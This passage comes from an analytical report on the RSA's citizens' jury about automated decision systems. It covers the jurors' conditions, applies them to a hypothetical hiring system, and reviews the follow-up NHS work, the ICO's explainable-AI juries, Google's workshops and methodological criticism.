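| Application | Legal requirements for equality and diversity in the system's use | Partly |
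| Application | Policies to protect against unemployment caused by ADS | No |

The omissions matter because the RSA repeats the seven points in its executive summary as the jurors' key conditions. An employer could satisfy all seven with software that rejected applicants automatically, as long as the employer explained its decisions and heard appeals. But the jurors insisted that professionals should make such decisions with the software's help. The RSA also stressed the human in the loop in its press release, so leaving this out of the figure looks like careless editing.

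Leaving out staff training weakens human oversight further. Jurors suspected that people would just accept the computer's output. "People are lazy," one said. They wanted staff to have the training and confidence to disagree. Durham had a safeguard, since its officers had to make their own forecasts whenever they used HART. According to Oswald and colleagues, the officers' forecasts matched the tool's only 55.5 percent of the time in early results, so the officers were evidently not just copying it.

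The jurors' demand for a legal right to an explanation went beyond the law at the time. The toolkit notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European data protection law that then applied in Britain, gave such a right only for decisions made entirely by machine. Involving a human in the decision, as the jurors also wanted, would remove that right. To have both, they needed a new law covering decisions that a computer informs but does not make.

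The list also leaves out the chance to opt out of ADS altogether, which several jurors had asked about. Experts told them that a private company might refuse to serve anyone who opted out, and that machines make too many decisions for a complete opt-out to be possible. The RSA suggests the right to withdraw as a question for a future jury, but does not explain why this one reached no conclusion on it.

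### Applying them to a hiring system

Suppose a supermarket chain wants software to shortlist applicants for management jobs. At the design stage, it would check that its records of past managers included enough women and people from minorities for the software to assess such applicants accurately. It would collect only information relevant to the job, keep it secure, and have the software recommend candidates to a recruiter, who would make the choice.

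While creating the system, the chain would name the people responsible for testing it and hire an outside auditor to check it for discrimination. It would also need another way to process applications if the software failed. Once the system was in use, the chain would tell applicants about it in the job advertisement, explain rejections and allow appeals. It would train its recruiters to question the software's recommendations and have a plan for staff whose work the software took over.

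Applicants could use the 16 questions that the jurors recommended to other citizens. These include "Will I know that ADS is being used?", "How can I challenge it?" and "Who's profiting?" A less obvious one is how people without access to technology get represented in the data. If the chain had trained its software only on online applications, the data might contain little about people who usually apply in person.

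The conditions still leave the chain with difficult choices. The jurors wanted predictions to come with a specified degree of accuracy but did not say how much was enough. They also wanted organisations to collect little data and to check for bias, but an auditor who doesn't know applicants' ethnicity will struggle to tell whether the software discriminates. The chain would have to count monitoring for bias as one of its reasons for needing data.

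Meeting the conditions also costs money. Thompson reported that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to the required ethical and legal standard. An organisation that adopts ADS to save money should include these costs in its estimate of the savings from the start.

### How strong the evidence is

Some conditions have more support than others. Jurors asked for audits in all three sectors, and the RSA reports that they wanted human oversight of significant decisions wherever the subject came up. The condition on anonymised data came mainly from the healthcare discussion. Protection against unemployment is on the list, but with no description of the policies the jurors had in mind. Without votes, the conditions cannot be ranked more precisely.

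The witnesses may also have influenced the results. The official in charge of HART and an academic who had worked on the rules for its use presented it to the jurors, and repeatedly assured them that it only supported officers' decisions. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching public trust in datafication*, argue from their own one-day jury that experts inevitably shape what jurors conclude. Even so, the RSA's jurors remained critical of the postcode data after hearing from both experts.

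The executive summary puts at least one piece of evidence in the wrong place. It prints one juror's remark, "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system", under both the NHS and policing. The remark belongs only under policing, because in the full chapter the juror goes on to talk about the police using facial recognition at Notting Hill. Anyone who read only the summary could conclude that jurors suspected NHS staff of bias, when the RSA's main finding about the NHS was that jurors trusted it.

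The claims about changes in attitude are the weakest. The organisers had the impression that the jury had calmed some fears, but the RSA quotes one juror who came away with "more questions and uncertainty because we learnt more". That may be a good result for a deliberation, but it doesn't show that the juror was reassured.

The RSA's prediction at the launch that public engagement could improve the YouGov figures is also doubtful. Engagement would very likely raise awareness but might not reduce opposition. The RSA itself noted in its 2018 position paper that support did not rise in line with familiarity, even for online content and adverts, the use people knew best.

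YouGov had asked people how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions, and 64 percent were uncomfortable. The RSA could easily have checked whether its jurors' views changed by asking them the same question on the first day and the last. Even a large change among 29 people would not have shown what a national programme could achieve, because most of the public will never spend four days questioning experts.

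## Who has used or cited the toolkit, and what did they make of it?

No organisation is on record as having used the toolkit to run a public deliberation, though one may have done so without publishing anything. The RSA's *Forum for ethical AI*, the project's archived web page, names no users. It describes the jury as the "first phase" of the work and doesn't mention a second. Several researchers have cited the Forum's reports, and two teams drew on them when designing their own discussions with the public.

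Two online catalogues also listed the toolkit: Explore AI Ethics, on 25 October 2019, and The Living Library, which collects writing on governance. Both relied largely on the RSA's own description, so the listings don't show that anyone had tested the advice. One reader of Singh's launch post, who ran an AI company and advised on ethics, complained that others had already produced much of this material. The reader had also answered a request for input and heard nothing back.

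### The follow-up with the NHS

In the toolkit, the RSA promised further work with NHS England on how to meet the jurors' conditions when bringing AI into healthcare. Singh's *Patient AI* (2019) followed, a short report on a project with NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital technology in the health service. NHSX commissioned the report, according to the HEFMA trade news article *Surviving the AI revolution in the NHS*. This is the clearest sign that a public body took an interest in the Forum's work.

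For the project, the RSA interviewed 12 professionals who developed, bought or used data-driven technology. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in June and July 2019, before the toolkit came out, so the project was not a trial of it. Singh writes that the jury had inspired the RSA and NHSX to look further into AI in the health system.

His main recommendations were to involve patients and clinicians in decisions about new technology, insist on good evidence, and create a network of "clinical champions" to encourage colleagues to use the technology. The interviewees wanted proof that a product worked outside the laboratory and was not biased against particular groups of patients. They favoured small pilots and continuous staff training. Some suspected that the NHS adopted technology for political or commercial reasons rather than to improve care.

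Some of this overlaps with the jurors' conditions, particularly on bias and training, but Singh does not explain how a hospital could meet each condition. In the interviews, a senior NHS clinician described a patient who asked whether they had a right to know if the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, and who would be responsible if the radiologist turned out to be wrong. The jurors wanted professionals to be able to overrule a system, but they didn't say whether the patient should hear about the disagreement.

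*Patient AI* is weaker evidence about patients than its title suggests. Singh writes that "clinicians and patients in our sample" were open to AI, although the RSA had interviewed only professionals. The summary of the RSA's article about the project, "Artificial intelligence in the NHS: fad – or the future?", describes the interviews as deliberation, but they do not meet the RSA's own definition because the interviewees did not discuss the issue together. Singh reports that practitioners were keen on a public conversation about AI, but the project did not include one.

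The RSA continued to work on deliberation elsewhere. mySociety's *Citizens assemblies are back in handbook form* (2020) describes the Innovation in Democracy Programme, which was supported by two government departments and led to the RSA's 2020 handbook.

### Responses from decision-makers

In the toolkit's executive summary and conclusion, the RSA reports no response from decision-makers, although it had planned an event where they would respond. It says only that the experts who took part felt they understood the public's reactions better, which is a benefit but doesn't commit anyone to anything.

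DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the jurors' conditions either. An annex to the toolkit refers readers to a post about the project but gives only the general address of DeepMind's blog. DeepMind mentions its support for the RSA in one sentence on its safety and ethics page but does not discuss the jurors' conclusions there. Involve's report on its roundtables with DeepMind links to the 2018 position paper, but the RSA wrote that paper before the jury had finished.

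DeepMind's silence is disappointing. It funded the jury and develops AI, so it could have explained which conditions it accepted and why it rejected the others. In his foreword to the toolkit, Taylor even argued that major technology companies should build deliberation into their own governance.

### The juries for the Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was more closely involved, having helped to run the RSA jury's session on explanations. In 2019, it and a patient safety research centre in Greater Manchester commissioned two juries of their own. These are easy to confuse with the RSA's because they also dealt with recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. In their criminal justice scenario, an AI system selected people to go through a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure, much as HART helped to select people for Checkpoint.

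The RSA did not prompt the ICO's project. In October 2017, an independent review recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions (ICO, 2019). The government took this up in April 2018, a month before the RSA's jury first met. Balaram and colleagues then argued that the public should help shape the guidance. They may have encouraged the ICO to hold juries, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

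The Jefferson Center, which helped run the juries, held the first in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the second in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March. Both juries had 18 members and heard the same evidence. They answered a narrower question than the RSA's, which was whether AI systems should give an explanation even if that makes decisions less accurate.

Van der Veer and colleagues report how 36 jurors voted in four scenarios, choosing between three imaginary systems in each. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert. System C was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

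| Scenario | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing people for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy in healthcare. The recruitment result is much less reliable, because 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B while those in Manchester split equally between the three systems. The RSA ran only one jury, so it could not tell whether a second group would have reached different conclusions.

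The organisers set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, not to match real systems. The votes therefore show what jurors would give up if they had to, and an organisation should first check whether its own system requires this trade-off. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the ICO also acknowledged that stressing the systems' accuracy but not their limitations may have led jurors to undervalue explanations.

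HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* reports that most of the ICO's jurors thought organisations need not explain an automated decision where they would not usually explain a human one. The RSA's jurors wanted a legal requirement to explain decisions. These findings may not conflict, because the ICO's jurors had to weigh explanations against accuracy in every scenario, while the RSA's jurors could put both on their list.

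The organisers of the 2019 juries used some of the Forum's research, but not the toolkit, which the RSA published eight months later. They tried to recruit jurors whose comfort with fully automated decisions matched the answers in the RSA's YouGov survey. Of the 36 jurors, 23 (64 percent) were uncomfortable with the idea, the same percentage as in the survey. This was a sensible way to avoid filling a jury with enthusiasts or opponents, and another organisation could copy it.

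### Workshops by Google researchers

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a study by a team mostly from Google and the market research company Ipsos, is the nearest thing to a use of the toolkit. It describes five workshops of 12 people each, held in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in November and December 2019. Each workshop lasted three hours and began with an hour's introduction to AI. Participants then discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law.

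Woodruff and colleagues write that British citizens' juries heavily inspired their materials. They cite the toolkit for the RSA's jury, the 2018 position paper for the YouGov survey, and two reports on the ICO's juries. It is hard to tell what they took from the RSA. They credit the ICO's juries for the choice between three systems with different strengths. Their opening exercise, a discussion of people's experiences of human decision-making, resembles the RSA's, but they do not say where it came from.

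They summarise the RSA's jury in half a sentence, saying that participants valued accountability and ethical development processes. That is accurate but leaves out almost everything an organisation could act on. They also cite the toolkit for the main result of the ICO's juries, which suggests that even specialists can confuse the two projects.

Woodruff and colleagues found that their participants wanted what they call "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the formal criteria. For example, a loan applicant might want to explain that she missed her payments because she was in hospital. The RSA's jurors had also wanted professionals to consider factors that a system left out. A human who only checks that the computer has applied the rules correctly would not satisfy either group.

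Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge a good argument against negotiability. Organisations often automate decisions to make them more consistent, and articulate or well-connected people may be better at getting exceptions. An organisation could let staff make exceptions but require them to record their reasons, so that an auditor could check who benefited.

### Criticism of the method

Kennedy and colleagues credit the RSA with admitting two things that reports on juries often neglect: organisers tend to frame the discussion from above, and the choice of jurors affects the result. They argue that experts and facilitators also affect the result, and that better recruitment or moderation cannot remove these effects.

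Their reference list gives the 2018 position paper as the source, but they were almost certainly reading the toolkit. They cite page 48 for the remark about framing, and the position paper's numbered pages end at 42. The toolkit has a very similar remark on page 50 and discusses juror selection on page 48.

Their evidence comes from a 12-person jury that met for one day in summer 2019 to set criteria for trustworthy data systems. Two of the three researchers were the expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator. The jurors drew up a first list of criteria, then heard a 20-minute talk by Helen Kennedy on five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems. The last risk was that people defer to computers because computers seem objective.

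Most of the questions afterwards were about that risk. The jurors then added six criteria, four of them directly related to it, including a requirement for human oversight. None of the six made the top five when the jurors ranked their criteria later that morning, but the five they agreed on at the end of the day included a demand for "human fail-safes".

Given the timing, the talk very likely influenced the jurors, although a second jury with a different talk would have provided stronger evidence. The RSA's jury heard other witnesses and also insisted on human oversight, so the demand probably did not come only from Kennedy's talk. However, the witnesses who presented HART had also stressed the human's role. An organisation that wants to know whether jurors care about something independently should ask them before the experts speak, as Kennedy and colleagues did.

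Kennedy and colleagues are wrong to write that earlier research, including the RSA's, had found a desire for oversight but had not given priority to its human side. The RSA reports that its jurors thought a human in the loop was crucial, though it made this easier to miss by leaving the condition out of its seven-point figure.

Their jury also casts doubt on the RSA's hope that engagement would calm people's fears. Jurors wrote down their feelings during the day. After the first discussion, before any expert had spoken, they were more worried about data-driven services than at the start, and none felt more positive. By the end of the morning most had mixed feelings. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, but these notes are better evidence than the RSA's impression that its jury had reassured people.

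*Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a paper on citizen juries in AI ethics, extends the criticism to the institutions behind a jury. It argues that the potential of juries depends on whether organisers examine their methods and institutional framing. For the Forum, that would include asking whether DeepMind's funding affected the choice of question.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

The RSA warned in the toolkit that ignoring the results of a deliberation could damage public trust. It could have tested this with its own jury, since there is little sign that decision-makers acted on the jury's conditions. But it does not appear to have asked the jurors a year later whether they thought anyone had listened, or whether they trusted the police, the NHS and technology companies more or less as a result.

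The ICO's juries were better placed to influence policy. Jurors met policymakers at a workshop in May 2019, and HeRC writes that the results fed into the ICO's national guidance on explaining AI decisions. HeRC was describing its own researchers' project, and it does not specify what the ICO changed because of the juries. Still, the ICO had guidance to write and asked a question that would help it do so, which fits the toolkit's advice to decide how to use the results before starting.

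One juror in the study by Kennedy and colleagues wrote that they would trust data-driven systems if organisations met the jury's most important criteria. This is consistent with the RSA's warning, because trust that depends on organisations acting may disappear if they don't. But this is one person's prediction, and nobody followed it up. Kennedy and colleagues also argue that distrust is often appropriate when an organisation handles data badly. If a police force ignored its own jury and local people then trusted it less, their distrust might be justified.
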